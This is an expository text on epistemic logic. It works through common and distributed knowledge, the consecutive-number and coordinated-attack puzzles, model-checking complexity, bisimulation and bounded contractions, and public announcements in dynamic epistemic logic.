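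Common knowledge depends on chains of steps between worlds because it requires that everyone in G knows φ, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. E_G² φ is true at w if φ is true at every world reachable from w in two steps, where each step can follow any member's relation, and E_Gᵏ φ is the same for k steps. So φ is not common knowledge at w if any chain, however long, leads from w to a world where φ is false. Distributed knowledge uses the intersection of the members' relations because a group that pools its information can exclude any world that one of its members can exclude.

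Common knowledge needs its own operator because it can depend on worlds any number of steps away, while a basic formula of depth k depends only on worlds within k steps. Adding this operator makes some reasoning tasks harder. Distributed knowledge also needs its own operator, because structures that agree on every formula of the basic language can still differ in what is distributed knowledge.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange these notions in a hierarchy. Common knowledge implies every Eᵏ, each Eᵏ⁺¹ implies Eᵏ, "everyone knows" implies "someone knows", and "someone knows" implies distributed knowledge. These levels coincide when processors base their knowledge entirely on one shared memory, but they are all different in a network where each processor has its own memory.

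### The consecutive-number puzzle

Anne and Bob each receive a number from 0 to 5. They know the numbers are consecutive, but each sees only their own. In *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024) use the case where Anne has 3 and Bob has 4.

Each world is a pair of numbers, with Anne's first, so the actual world is (3,4). Anne sees her 3 and considers (3,4) and (3,2) possible. Bob sees his 4 and considers (3,4) and (5,4) possible. Following the relations from (3,4) gives five worlds.

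| World | Anne considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| (5,4) | (5,4) | (5,4), (3,4) |
| **(3,4)** | (3,4), (3,2) | (3,4), (5,4) |
| (3,2) | (3,2), (3,4) | (3,2), (1,2) |
| (1,2) | (1,2), (1,0) | (1,2), (3,2) |
| (1,0) | (1,0), (1,2) | (1,0) |

Leaving out the arrows from each world to itself, the worlds form a chain in which Bob and Anne alternate:

(5,4) —Bob— **(3,4)** —Anne— (3,2) —Bob— (1,2) —Anne— (1,0)

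The chain stops at (5,4) because Anne, holding 5, knows that Bob can't have 6. It stops at (1,0) because Bob, holding 0, knows that Anne has 1. Each step changes one number by 2, so Anne's number stays odd in every chain from (3,4), and no chain reaches the other five consecutive pairs, where her number is even.

At (3,4), both agents know that Anne's number is at least 3, since this is true at (3,4), (3,2) and (5,4), the states that at least one of them considers possible. But Anne doesn't know that Bob knows it. She considers (3,2) possible, where Bob has 2 and considers (1,2) possible, and at (1,2) her number is 1. So everyone knows the fact (E), but not everyone knows that everyone knows it (E²), and it is not common knowledge.

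Anne's number is odd at all five worlds, so it is common knowledge that her number is odd, although nobody has said so. It is also common knowledge that Bob's number is even and at most 4.

The proposition "neither number is 0" is false only at (1,0), which is three steps from the actual world. So everyone knows it (E), and everyone knows that everyone knows it (E²), but E³ is false. If the range were larger and the numbers were 999 and 1000, the proposition would hold at 998 levels of "everyone knows" and still not be common knowledge.

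Neither Anne nor Bob knows that the numbers are 3 and 4, but this is distributed knowledge because (3,4) is the only world that both consider possible. They would both know it if they told each other their numbers.

### Common knowledge as a fixed point

Common knowledge seems to require infinitely many pieces of knowledge, but Fagin and colleagues use a puzzle about muddy children to explain how people can acquire it. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy. Both already knew this, but neither knew that the other did, because each thought their own forehead might be clean. If the father had told each child separately, they would still lack common knowledge, even if each had secretly overheard him telling the other, because neither would know that the other had been listening.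 An open announcement creates common knowledge because it puts the children in a situation where everyone knows both that at least one child is muddy and that they are in this situation.

The fixed-point axiom states the same idea formally:

C_G φ ↔ E_G(φ ∧ C_G φ).

For the left-to-right direction, suppose φ is true at every world that a chain from w reaches, and let v be any world one step from w. Then φ is true at v. It is also true at every world that a chain from v reaches, because putting the step from w to v in front of that chain gives a chain from w. For the other direction, suppose φ and C_G φ are both true at every world one step from w. The first step of any chain from w leads to such a world, so φ is true at the end of the chain, whether it stops there or goes on. The proof works for any accessibility relations.

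C_G φ is thus a solution for X of the equation X ↔ E_G(φ ∧ X). If the relations are reflexive, a contradiction is also a solution, and so is C_G(φ ∧ ψ) for any ψ. Common knowledge of φ is the *greatest* solution, the one that all the others imply.

One can find the worlds where φ is common knowledge by starting with X as the set of all worlds and repeatedly replacing X with the set where E_G(φ ∧ X) is true. If φ is "Anne's number is at least 3", the first round reduces the puzzle's five worlds to (5,4) and (3,4), where both agents know φ. The second leaves only (5,4), and the third leaves nothing, so φ is not common knowledge at any of the five worlds. If φ is "Anne's number is odd", all five worlds remain after every round. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) uses this procedure to show, for its own belief operators, that the greatest solution is equivalent to the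 infinite series of levels.

There is also a rule for proving common knowledge without examining chains. If φ → E_G(ψ ∧ φ) is true at every world of a structure, then so is φ → C_G ψ. This is because every step from a world where φ is true leads to a world where both φ and ψ are true. In the puzzle, let both φ and ψ be "Anne's number is odd". If her number is odd, Anne sees that it is, and Bob sees that his own is even and infers that hers is odd. So whenever Anne's number is odd, that fact is common knowledge.

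### Lewis, Aumann and partitions

*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) credits Lewis with the term "common knowledge" and its first explicit definition. Aumann brought the concept into economics in 1976, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with the first formalization. He used it to prove that if two people start from the same probabilities, and the probabilities they now assign to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

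The *meet* of several of Aumann's partitions is the finest partition that is at least as coarse as each of them. An event is common knowledge at w exactly when it contains the cell of the meet that includes w, so a single comparison of sets replaces infinitely many levels of "everyone knows". In the number puzzle the meet has two cells, one for each chain. The *join* is the coarsest partition that is at least as fine as each of them, and an event is distributed knowledge at w exactly when it contains the cell of the join that includes w. In the puzzle each cell of the join is a single world, so the actual pair is always distributed knowledge.

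### The laws of group knowledge

If the agents' relations are equivalence relations, common knowledge and distributed knowledge obey all the laws of S5. "Everyone knows" (E) does not, because a union of transitive relations need not be transitive. In the puzzle, everyone knows that Anne's number is at least 3, but not everyone knows that everyone knows it, so axiom 4 fails for E.

Common knowledge always obeys axiom 4, because joining two chains of accessibility steps gives another chain. Individual knowledge need not obey it, so common knowledge in a group of one can be less than what its member knows. *Comparing Knowledge* (2025) notes that individual knowledge is always a special case of distributed knowledge but not, in general, of common knowledge. In Williamson's tree example, when the tree is 10 units tall, Anne knows that it is at least 9 units tall. But chains of steps lead from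 10 to every height, so this is not common knowledge even in a group containing only Anne.

When a group gains members, its common knowledge stays the same or shrinks, while its distributed knowledge stays the same or grows.

One can also combine common and distributed knowledge. *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge* (Shi 2025) describes a card game in which Bob and Carter form a team and share one card, and Alice holds another. Alice openly looks at the shared card, and the team openly looks at hers. Alice now knows whatever follows from her own earlier information together with what Bob and Carter commonly knew. The team now commonly knows what would earlier have been common knowledge between two imaginary agents, one with Bob's and Alice's combined information and one with Carter's and Alice's.

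The team then commonly knows at least everything Alice knows. Each step along an imaginary agent's relation is also a step along Alice's relation and along Bob's or Carter's. Alice's relation is transitive, so a chain of such steps leads only to worlds that she considers possible after looking at the shared card.

### The coordinated attack

Two generals, A and B, are camped on separate hills above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, who may get lost or captured. Jim Gray posed the problem in 1978, and Halpern and Moses analysed it in terms of common knowledge.

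A sends the message "let's attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether it has arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, so A acknowledges that, and so on. Let w_k be the world where exactly k messages arrive and the next one is lost, and let n be the world where A has no plan and sends nothing. These worlds form a chain like the one in the number puzzle:

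n —B— w₀ —A— w₁ —B— w₂ —A— w₃ — ...

General B can't tell n from w₀, because no message reaches B in either. General A can't tell w₀ from w₁, because in both A sends the plan and hears nothing back. In both w₁ and w₂, B has received the plan and sent an acknowledgement, but doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

A wants to attack at dawn in every world except n. The distance from w_k to n is k + 1 steps, so at w_k, Eᵏ is true of A's plan and Eᵏ⁺¹ is not. Each successful delivery moves the actual world one step further from n but never removes a link. If the generals agree in advance to stop after a certain number of messages, the sender of the last one still can't tell whether it arrived.

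It follows that the generals never attack. The proof assumes that each general's action depends only on what that general has observed, that neither attacks without the other, and that neither attacks if no message arrives. Suppose they attack in w_k, with k at least 1. One of them can't tell w_k from w_{k−1}, so that general also attacks in w_{k−1}, and the other does too because neither attacks alone. Repeating the argument leads to an attack in w₀, where no message arrives, which contradicts the last assumption.

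Halpern and Moses also derive the result from common knowledge. Whenever the generals attack, each knows that both are attacking, so by the induction rule the attack is common knowledge. They also prove that unreliable messages never create common knowledge. At any time, a group has common knowledge of exactly the facts it would have if no message had arrived, given the same starting conditions and clock readings. The proof removes the messages one by one, starting with the latest. Some member other than the recipient can't tell whether that message arrived, so the worlds with and without it are linked. The same worlds can be reached from both, so the same facts are common knowledge in both. The group can still gain common knowledge from other sources. If everyone sees the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

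The result shows that no finite number of levels is always enough in practice. In the muddy children puzzle, k muddy children need only Eᵏ to work out that they are muddy. The generals can reach Eᵏ for any k if enough messages arrive, but no k is enough for them. They could, however, achieve a weaker goal. If the chance of losing a message is known, it is easy to design a procedure under which, if one general attacks, the other very probably does too.

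### Common knowledge and simultaneity

Reliable messages don't always produce common knowledge. Suppose a message always arrives, either at once or after exactly one second, and doesn't state when it was sent. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the recipient has it. The recipient has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows this, because it may have arrived at once. The sender then has to allow for the recipient's wait. Each further level of "the sender knows that the recipient knows" takes another second, so common knowledge never arises. If delivery always took exactly one second, the message would be common knowledge after one second.

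Common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same instant. By the fixed-point axiom, once a fact is common knowledge every member knows that it is, so every member's information has to change at that moment. Real systems have small uncertainties about timing, and Halpern and Moses prove that no new fact can become common knowledge in such systems. They apply this to people too, since even the children listening to their father don't all understand him at exactly the same moment.

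This is hard to accept, since people and computers routinely reach agreements. Halpern and Moses reply that only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and that a simplified model without timing differences is often good enough. They also define weaker notions, such as *ε-common knowledge*, in which everyone comes to know the fact within a short interval ε. It is the greatest solution of the corresponding fixed-point equation. The infinite series of levels is weaker here, so the two definitions are no longer equivalent.

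Gonczarowski and Moses redefine common knowledge in terms of what each agent knows when a particular event happens to that agent, rather than what all the agents know at a single moment. Suppose a pigeon always delivers its note between seven and eight hours after release. When releasing the pigeon, the sender knows that the recipient, on reading the note, will know that the sender knew its content at release, and so on. The content of the note is then common knowledge in the new sense, even though the release and the reading are not simultaneous. The two definitions agree when knowledge doesn't change over time.

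The new definition explains why timing differences of a few milliseconds rarely matter, but it doesn't help Gray's generals, because it requires that the two events either both happen or both fail to happen, and the messenger may set out and never arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses make the same distinction when they consider a related game by Ariel Rubinstein, in which electronic messages can get lost. They conclude that common knowledge is absent there in practice as well as formally.

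### Common belief and pooled belief

Common belief can be defined by chains in the same way as common knowledge, except that a chain must have at least one step. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of common knowledge adds an arrow from each world to itself. This changes nothing when the agents' relations are already reflexive, but for belief it would make every common belief true. Suppose the coin shows heads, but from both the heads world and the tails world, Anne and Bob have access only to the tails world. They then have a false common belief that the coin shows tails.

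If each agent's belief obeys KD45, common belief keeps axioms D and 4 but loses axiom 5. The structure in which Bob misreads Anne's expression is a counterexample. At h, Anne believes that the coin shows heads, so it is not common belief that it shows tails. But Bob considers only t possible, and at t it is common belief that the coin shows tails. So at h the agents lack this common belief without commonly believing that they lack it, which violates axiom 5.

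Ågotnes (2026), in *Common Belief Revisited*, determines exactly what replaces axiom 5. One replacement is

C(Cφ → φ),

which means that it is common belief that whatever is commonly believed is true. It holds because any world that an agent considers possible has an arrow to itself for that agent, as the Euclidean property requires. Andreas Herzig had conjectured that nothing else was needed, but Ågotnes shows that there is one more axiom, and that it depends on the number of agents.

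With two agents, suppose chains from w lead to three worlds, where φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are true respectively. Two of the three chains must begin with a step by the same agent. The Euclidean property links the first worlds on those two chains, so each of these worlds leads to both endpoints. This justifies the axiom, which states that if three formulas are each compatible with common belief, then common belief allows a situation in which at least two of them are each still compatible with common belief. With three agents, each chain can begin with a different agent, so the argument fails. For n agents, the axiom needs n + 1 formulas.

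Distributed knowledge is consistent when every agent's relation is reflexive, because the actual world is then in the intersection of the sets of worlds the agents consider possible. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) points out that this intersection can be empty for beliefs under KD45. If Bob misreads Anne's expression, she considers only h possible and he considers only t possible, so no world is left when they pool their beliefs. The truth clause then makes every formula a distributed belief, including contradictions, and doesn't determine whether Anne or Bob should change their mind.

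## Checking formulas and recognising equivalent structures

A program that stores knowledge in a Kripke structure routinely has to check whether a formula is true in the structure, and whether two structures are equivalent, meaning that the same formulas are true in both. Both checks are feasible even for fairly large structures. Deciding whether *any* structure makes a formula true is much harder.

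### Model checking by labelling

Model checking means deciding whether a given formula is true at a given world of a given finite structure. A program could apply the truth clauses directly, starting from the whole formula and following arrows, but in a small structure it would evaluate the same subformula at the same world many times. If every world has two accessible worlds, for example, a formula of depth 20 produces about a million chains of steps.

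The standard procedure starts with the smallest subformulas and records each result:

1. List the subformulas of φ from shortest to longest, so that the parts of a formula come before the formula itself.
2. For a basic fact, look up in the valuation whether it holds at each world.
3. For ¬ψ and ψ ∧ χ, combine the labels that each world already has.
4. For K_i ψ, go through agent i's arrows. Label a world true if all of its arrows for i lead to worlds where ψ has the label true.

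Here are the labels for "Bob knows that Anne knows whether the coin shows heads", in the two-world structure after Anne has looked:

| Subformula | At h | At t |
|---|---|---|
| p | True | False |
| ¬p | False | True |
| K_a p | True | False |
| K_a ¬p | False | True |
| K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p | True | True |
| K_b(K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p) | True | True |

The size of a structure is its number of worlds plus the number of arrows for all agents together. The coin structure has two worlds, two arrows for Anne and four for Bob, so its size is 8. Checking each subformula takes at most one pass over the worlds and arrows, and a formula has no more subformulas than symbols, so the running time is at most proportional to the size of the structure times the length of the formula. The number of agents affects this bound only through their arrows.

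Van der Meyden states in *Model Checking and Axiomatization* that common knowledge doesn't change this. To label C_G φ, the program starts from the worlds where φ is false and searches backwards along the arrows of G's members. C_G φ is false at every world the search reaches by at least one arrow and true at the others. The search needs to use each arrow only once.

However, formula length can hide extra work. Each further "everyone knows" adds a fixed number of symbols if the language has the operator E_G, but at least doubles the length if it is written out for two agents using K_a and K_b. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) uses this example to show that two languages can express the same things although one needs exponentially longer formulas.

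The size of the structure is usually the bigger problem. With n independent basic facts there can be 2ⁿ worlds even for one agent, so 30 facts can require about a billion worlds. The time bound also assumes that the program can quickly look up which facts hold at a world. If the worlds are chess positions and the basic fact is "White can win from here", a single lookup could take longer than the rest of the check.

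### Satisfiability

A formula is *satisfiable* in a class of structures if it is true at some world of some structure in the class. For example, K_a p ∧ K_b ¬p is not satisfiable in S5, since p can't be both true and false at the actual world. The corresponding formula for belief is satisfiable in KD45, for example in the structure in which Bob misreads Anne's expression. A formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable, so a program that decides satisfiability also decides validity. The program can also check whether ψ follows from an agent's information φ, since it does exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ is not satisfiable.

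A program can decide whether a formula is satisfiable in one of the usual classes of structures, even though each class is infinite, because a satisfiable formula of length n is always satisfiable in a structure of that class with at most 2ⁿ worlds. We get this structure by merging worlds that agree on all subformulas of the formula, of which there are at most n, and then choosing the arrows so that the result stays in the class. A program could therefore try every structure up to that size, but there are far too many to do this in practice. For a formula of length 10 there can be 1,024 worlds, and a single agent has 2^1,048,576 possible relations on them.

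There are better methods, and computer scientists use complexity classes to describe how much better they can get. Four classes matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Model checking is in P.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one may take much longer. An example is satisfiability in propositional logic, where a solution is a row of the truth table.
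- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPTIME** contains the problems that a program can solve in exponential time, for example in 2ⁿ steps.

Each class includes the ones before it. NP is included in PSPACE, for example, because a program can try all the proposed solutions one after another and reuse the same memory. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* gives these results for satisfiability:

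| Logic | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5, KD45 | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| K, T, S4 | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

In S5 with one agent, we can assume that every world is accessible from every other. If φ is true at some world, we keep that world and, for each false subformula Kψ, one world where ψ is false. Every subformula of φ keeps its truth value at the remaining worlds, and there are at most as many of these worlds as symbols in φ. So if φ is satisfiable, it is satisfiable in a structure of this size, and the labelling procedure can check a proposed structure in polynomial time. The argument for KD45 is similar.

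With several agents, the worlds that we keep can require further worlds. If Anne doesn't know whether Bob knows p, there must be a world accessible to her where he doesn't know p, and from that world he must have access to one where p is false. The number of worlds can grow exponentially with modal depth, but a program can explore one branch at a time and then erase it, so it needs little memory. This method fails for common knowledge, because a short formula containing C_G can force a chain of exponentially many worlds, for instance by requiring each step along the chain to add 1 to a binary number.

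Polynomial-time methods for the first two columns are unlikely but not ruled out, because nobody has proved that NP or PSPACE is larger than P. P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so no program can decide satisfiability in polynomial time once several agents and common knowledge are involved. These limits apply to the worst case, and existing programs solve many large instances of NP-complete problems quickly.

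Model checking is easier than satisfiability because the input includes the full structure. In *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, Lorini (2019) instead describes each agent by a *belief base*, a set of formulas the agent explicitly believes, and counts a world as accessible if all of these formulas are true there. This description can be far shorter than the structure it defines, but it makes model checking PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

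### Bisimulation

In Fagin and colleagues' two-world example, an arrow goes from s to t, another goes from t to itself, and p is true at both worlds. The same formulas are true at s and t, and also at a single world with p true and an arrow to itself. Checking formulas one by one can't establish that two worlds agree on all of them, because there are infinitely many. Bisimulation replaces this with a finite check on worlds and arrows.

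A *bisimulation* between two structures M and M′ is a non-empty relation Z between their worlds that satisfies three conditions whenever it links w to w′:

- **Atom:** the same basic facts hold at w and w′.
- **Forth:** if w R_i v, there is a world v′ with w′ R′_i v′ such that Z links v to v′.
- **Back:** if w′ R′_i v′, there is a world v with w R_i v such that Z links v to v′.

Two worlds are *bisimilar* if some bisimulation links them, and two epistemic states are bisimilar if their actual worlds are. In the example, the relation that links both s and t to the single looping world is a bisimulation. An infinite chain of worlds where p is true is also bisimilar to that world, so no formula can express that a structure is finite.

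Bisimilar worlds satisfy the same formulas. The proof is by induction on formula length. The atom condition covers basic facts. If two worlds agree on φ and on ψ, they agree on ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ. Suppose that Z links w to w′ and K_i ψ is true at w, and let v′ be any world accessible to i from w′. By the back condition, Z links v′ to some v that is accessible to i from w. Since ψ is true at v, it is true at v′ by induction. This holds for every such v′, so K_i ψ is true at w′. The forth condition gives the other direction in the same way. The proof also works for C_G, because one can match a chain of arrows step by step.

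Conversely, if two worlds in finite structures satisfy the same formulas, they are bisimilar. To prove this, let Z link every pair of worlds that satisfy the same formulas. The atom condition is immediate. Suppose forth fails. Then there are linked worlds w and w′ and a world v with w R_i v such that every world accessible to i from w′ differs from v on some formula. For each of these accessible worlds, choose a formula true at v and false there, and let χ be the conjunction of the chosen formulas. (If there are none, let χ be p ∨ ¬p.) Agent i considers χ possible at w but not at w′, so w and w′ differ on ¬K_i ¬χ, which contradicts the assumption that they satisfy the same formulas. The argument for back is the same.

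This proof needs the conjunction to be finite. Suppose one structure has a starting world with separate chains of every finite length, and a second structure is the same but also has an endless chain. The same facts are true at every world. The truth of each formula depends only on worlds within some finite number of steps, so it has the same truth value at the start of the endless chain as at the start of a long enough finite one. The two starting worlds therefore satisfy the same formulas, but they aren't bisimilar, since no world on a finite chain is bisimilar to one on the endless chain.

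### Distributed knowledge escapes bisimulation

Suppose Anne and Bob each hold a card marked 0 or 1 and see only their own, and a coin under a cup shows heads exactly when the two cards match. The only basic fact is p, "the coin shows heads". The four worlds are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with Anne's card first, and p is true at 00 and 11. In each world, Anne and Bob each consider one heads world and one tails world possible. So this structure is bisimilar to the two-world coin structure from before Anne looks, in which neither can tell h from t. The bisimulation links 00 and 11 to h, and 01 and 10 to t.

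At 00, Anne considers only 00 and 01 possible, and Bob considers only 00 and 10 possible. The only world that both consider possible is 00, so it is distributed knowledge that the coin shows heads. In the two-world structure, both consider h and t possible, so this is not distributed knowledge at h. The two epistemic states therefore differ in distributed knowledge although they are bisimilar.

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* uses a pair of structures of this shape to point out a puzzle. At 00, Anne and Bob know exactly the same formulas as each other, and the same formulas as at h, so it is unclear what they could tell each other that would reveal the coin. Some researchers conclude that we should evaluate distributed knowledge only in structures without bisimilar duplicates, in which case there would be none here. Another possible answer is that Anne could say "I have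 a 0", but the language has no basic fact for this. If the modeller adds basic facts for the cards, 00 and 11 no longer satisfy the same formulas, and the mismatch disappears.

One can also keep the language and strengthen bisimulation. A *group bisimulation* must match the exact set of agents who have an arrow from one world to another, instead of matching each agent's arrows separately. Anne and Bob both have an arrow from h to t, but each arrow from 00 to a tails world belongs to only one of them, so h and 00 are not group bisimilar. Group bisimulation preserves distributed knowledge as well as everything that ordinary bisimulation preserves.

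### Contraction by partition refinement

If two worlds of the same structure are bisimilar, one of them is redundant for individual and common knowledge. The *contraction* of an epistemic state merges all bisimilar worlds. A program first deletes the worlds that no chain of arrows from the actual world reaches, and then finds the bisimilar ones by *partition refinement*:

1. Put worlds in the same block if the same basic facts hold at them.
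2. Split a block whenever two of its worlds differ, for some agent, in which blocks their arrows lead to.
3. Repeat the second step until no block splits.

Each block then becomes one world of the contraction. Agent i has an arrow from one block to another if some world in the first has an i-arrow to a world in the second. The contraction is the smallest structure bisimilar to the original.

Suppose that while Bob was out of the room, Anne either left the cup alone or lifted it to look at the coin, using either her left hand or her right. Bob knows only this. The only basic fact is again p. The model has six worlds, h₀, h_L, h_R, t₀, t_L and t_R, where the subscript 0 means that Anne didn't look. Bob has access to all six from each of them. Anne can't tell h₀ from t₀, and from each of the other four worlds she has access only to that world.

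The first blocks are {h₀, h_L, h_R} and {t₀, t_L, t_R}. From h₀, Anne's arrows lead to both blocks, but from h_L and h_R they lead only to the heads block, so h₀ splits off. t₀ splits off by the same argument. The blocks are now {h₀}, {h_L, h_R}, {t₀} and {t_L, t_R}, and the next round splits none of them. The contraction has four worlds, which record whether Anne looked and how the coin lies, but not which hand she used. Its size is 26, compared with 50 for the original.

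Partition refinement is fast because every round except the last creates at least one new block, so there are never more rounds than worlds. It can also decide whether two epistemic states are bisimilar. The program refines the two structures as one and checks whether their actual worlds end up in the same block. A program that compares many states can do better with *ordered* partition refinement, a variant that Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann developed in 2021. It gives bisimilar states identical contractions, so the program only has to check whether two contracted states are the same. Planners use this to recognise states they have already reached.

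Contraction doesn't always help. In the number puzzle, suppose the only basic fact is "one of the numbers is 0", which is true only at (1,0).

| Round | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Start | {(5,4), (3,4), (3,2), (1,2)}, {(1,0)} |
| 1 | {(5,4), (3,4), (3,2)}, {(1,2)}, {(1,0)} |
| 2 | {(5,4), (3,4)}, {(3,2)}, {(1,2)}, {(1,0)} |
| 3 | {(5,4)}, {(3,4)}, {(3,2)}, {(1,2)}, {(1,0)} |

Only Anne's arrow from (1,2) leads directly to (1,0), so only (1,2) splits off in the first round. Each later round splits off the next world in the chain, and no worlds merge in the end. The worlds (3,4) and (5,4) stay together until the third round because no formula of depth 2 or less distinguishes them.

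### Equivalence up to a fixed depth

In general, two worlds are still together after b rounds exactly when they agree on all formulas of modal depth at most b, where b is any whole number (not Bob). The corresponding relation between two epistemic states is a *b-bisimulation*. It is a nested sequence of relations Z_b ⊆ ... ⊆ Z_1 ⊆ Z_0 that satisfies these conditions:

- Z_b links the actual worlds.
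- If Z_0 links two worlds, the same basic facts hold at both.
- If Z_{h+1} links w to w′, every arrow from w has a matching arrow from w′ for the same agent, and vice versa, such that Z_h links the worlds they lead to.

Each step along an arrow uses up one level of depth, as does each nested K operator in a formula. Finite epistemic states are therefore b-bisimilar exactly when they agree on all formulas up to depth b. The two structures that Bezhanishvili and van der Hoek drew for "p is true, and neither a nor b knows it" are 1-bisimilar but not 2-bisimilar. For every b, some b-bisimilar states disagree about what is common knowledge.

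If we care only about formulas up to depth b, a smaller structure should be enough. The obvious method is to stop partition refinement after b rounds and merge the worlds in each block. This *standard b-contraction* is b-bisimilar to the original, but *Better Bounded Bisimulation Contractions* (Bolander and Burigana, 2024) shows that it can be much larger than necessary.

One example is a chain of b + 1 worlds for one agent, w_b, w_{b−1}, ..., w_0. Each world has one arrow, to the next world, except w_0, which has none. The fact p is true at all of them. Evaluating a formula of depth b at w_b can follow the arrows as far as w_0, but detecting that w_0 has no arrow would take one more step. The chain, with w_b as the actual world, is therefore b-bisimilar to a single world with p true and an arrow to itself.

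The standard b-contraction merges no worlds in this chain, so it keeps all b + 1 of them, although one would be enough. K(p ∧ ¬p) is true only at w_0, because an agent "knows" a contradiction only at a world with no accessible worlds. Putting i copies of ¬K¬ in front gives a formula that is true only at w_i. For every i below b, this formula has depth at most b, so it separates w_i from all the other worlds.

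Since w_0 has no arrow, the chain violates axiom D and isn't a plausible model of belief. But the same thing happens with ordinary knowledge in the number puzzle. With b = 2 and (3,4) as the actual world, the only world where a number is 0 is three steps away. A single world where neither number is 0, with an arrow to itself for each agent, is therefore 2-bisimilar to the whole state, while the standard 2-contraction has the four blocks from round 2.

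### Rooted contractions

The standard contraction requires merged worlds to agree up to depth b, wherever they are in the structure. But a formula of depth b at the actual world has only b − d levels of modal operators left to evaluate after d steps, so the contraction needs to preserve a world at distance d only up to depth b − d. Bolander and Burigana call b − d the *bound* of the world. The actual world has bound b, and worlds with a negative bound don't affect the formula's truth.

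World x can replace world y if x's bound is at least as large as y's and the two agree up to the depth of y's bound. We can then delete y and redirect its incoming arrows to x. In Bolander and Burigana's chain, w_b and w_{b−1} agree up to depth b − 1, which is the bound of w_{b−1}. So we can delete w_{b−1} and redirect the arrow from w_b to w_b itself. The rest of the chain is now unreachable, so only w_b remains, with an arrow to itself.

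Redirecting arrows can preserve equivalence where merging worlds would not. Suppose b = 2 and the actual world, where p is true, has arrows to a q-world and an r-world. The r-world has no outgoing arrows, but the q-world has an arrow to a second r-world, which has an arrow to another p-world. Merging the two r-worlds would create a two-arrow path from the actual world to the second p-world, so the agent would consider it possible that they consider p possible, which was false before. Redirecting the q-world's arrow to the first r-world avoids this and leaves three worlds. No equivalent structure can have fewer, since p, q and r each need a world.

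The *rooted b-contraction* keeps a world only if no world with a larger bound can stand in for it, and keeps only one world from any group whose members can stand in for each other. It is b-bisimilar to the original structure. No b-bisimilar structure has fewer worlds, because each world in the contraction must have a counterpart there that agrees with it up to that world's bound. If two worlds in the contraction shared a counterpart, they would agree with each other up to the smaller of their bounds. One could then stand in for the other, so the contraction would not have kept both.

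This construction can still have unnecessary arrows. For example, if a world with bound 1 has two arrows for the same agent to worlds with the same facts, it needs only one of them. A refined version fixes an order on the worlds and always uses the first suitable target, which also minimises the number of arrows.

The rooted contraction can be exponentially smaller than the standard contraction. Bolander and Burigana prove this with a binary tree of height b, which has 2^(b+1) − 1 worlds. One accessibility relation runs from each world to its two children, and a different basic fact holds at each level. A second relation runs from the worlds at the bottom back to worlds on the leftmost branch, with a different set of targets for each bottom world. These extra arrows make any two worlds on the same level differ on some formula of depth at most b, so the standard contraction keeps the whole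 tree. But evaluating such a formula at the root takes at most b steps, which is enough to reach the bottom worlds but not to follow the extra arrows from them. The rooted contraction therefore needs only one world per level, or b + 1 in total. For b = 10, that is 11 worlds instead of 2,047. Bolander and Burigana designed this tree to make the gap as wide as possible, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for a typical structure.

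The refined version's result depends on the chosen order of the worlds, so two b-bisimilar states can have different rooted contractions, which is a drawback for programs that compare states. Bolander and colleagues remove this dependence with *canonical* b-contractions, which are identical whenever the original states are b-bisimilar.

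## How actions and announcements change a Kripke structure

A Kripke structure describes what agents know or believe at one moment. When somebody makes an announcement or looks under a cup, the agents' knowledge changes, and the modeller needs a new structure to describe it. In the example of Anne's open look at the coin, the modeller wrote down the new structure directly. *Dynamic epistemic logic* (DEL) provides rules for computing the new structure from the old one and a description of what happened.

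### Public announcements delete worlds

The simplest case is a *public announcement*, a true statement that everyone openly hears and believes. Jan Plaza published the first logic of such announcements in 1989. Announcing φ deletes every world where φ is false and all arrows to and from it. The remaining worlds keep their facts and the arrows between them. The formula [φ!]ψ means "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". It is true at a world w if ψ is true at w in the new structure. It is also true if φ is false at w, because nobody can truthfully announce φ there.

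In the number puzzle, Anne has 3 and Bob has 4. Suppose Bob announces that he doesn't know Anne's number, and Anne then announces that she doesn't know his.

| Stage | Worlds and the agents who can't tell neighbours apart |
|---|---|
| Start | (5,4) —Bob— **(3,4)** —Anne— (3,2) —Bob— (1,2) —Anne— (1,0) |
| After Bob's announcement | (5,4) —Bob— **(3,4)** —Anne— (3,2) —Bob— (1,2) |
| After Anne's announcement | **(3,4)** —Anne— (3,2) |

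As Bolander and colleagues point out, Bob's statement is false only at (1,0), where he holds 0 and can infer that Anne has 1. At (3,4), Anne and Bob consider the same pairs possible as before. Both already knew that Bob didn't know Anne's number, and each knew that the other knew this, but his statement makes it common knowledge. At (1,2), for example, Anne could now infer that Bob has 2, not 0.

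Anne's statement is therefore false at two worlds, (5,4) and (1,2). Once these are removed, Bob knows that Anne has 3, since he has 4 at only one of the two remaining worlds. Anne still doesn't know his number. If Bob announced that he now knows her number, it wouldn't help her, because he knows it at both remaining worlds.

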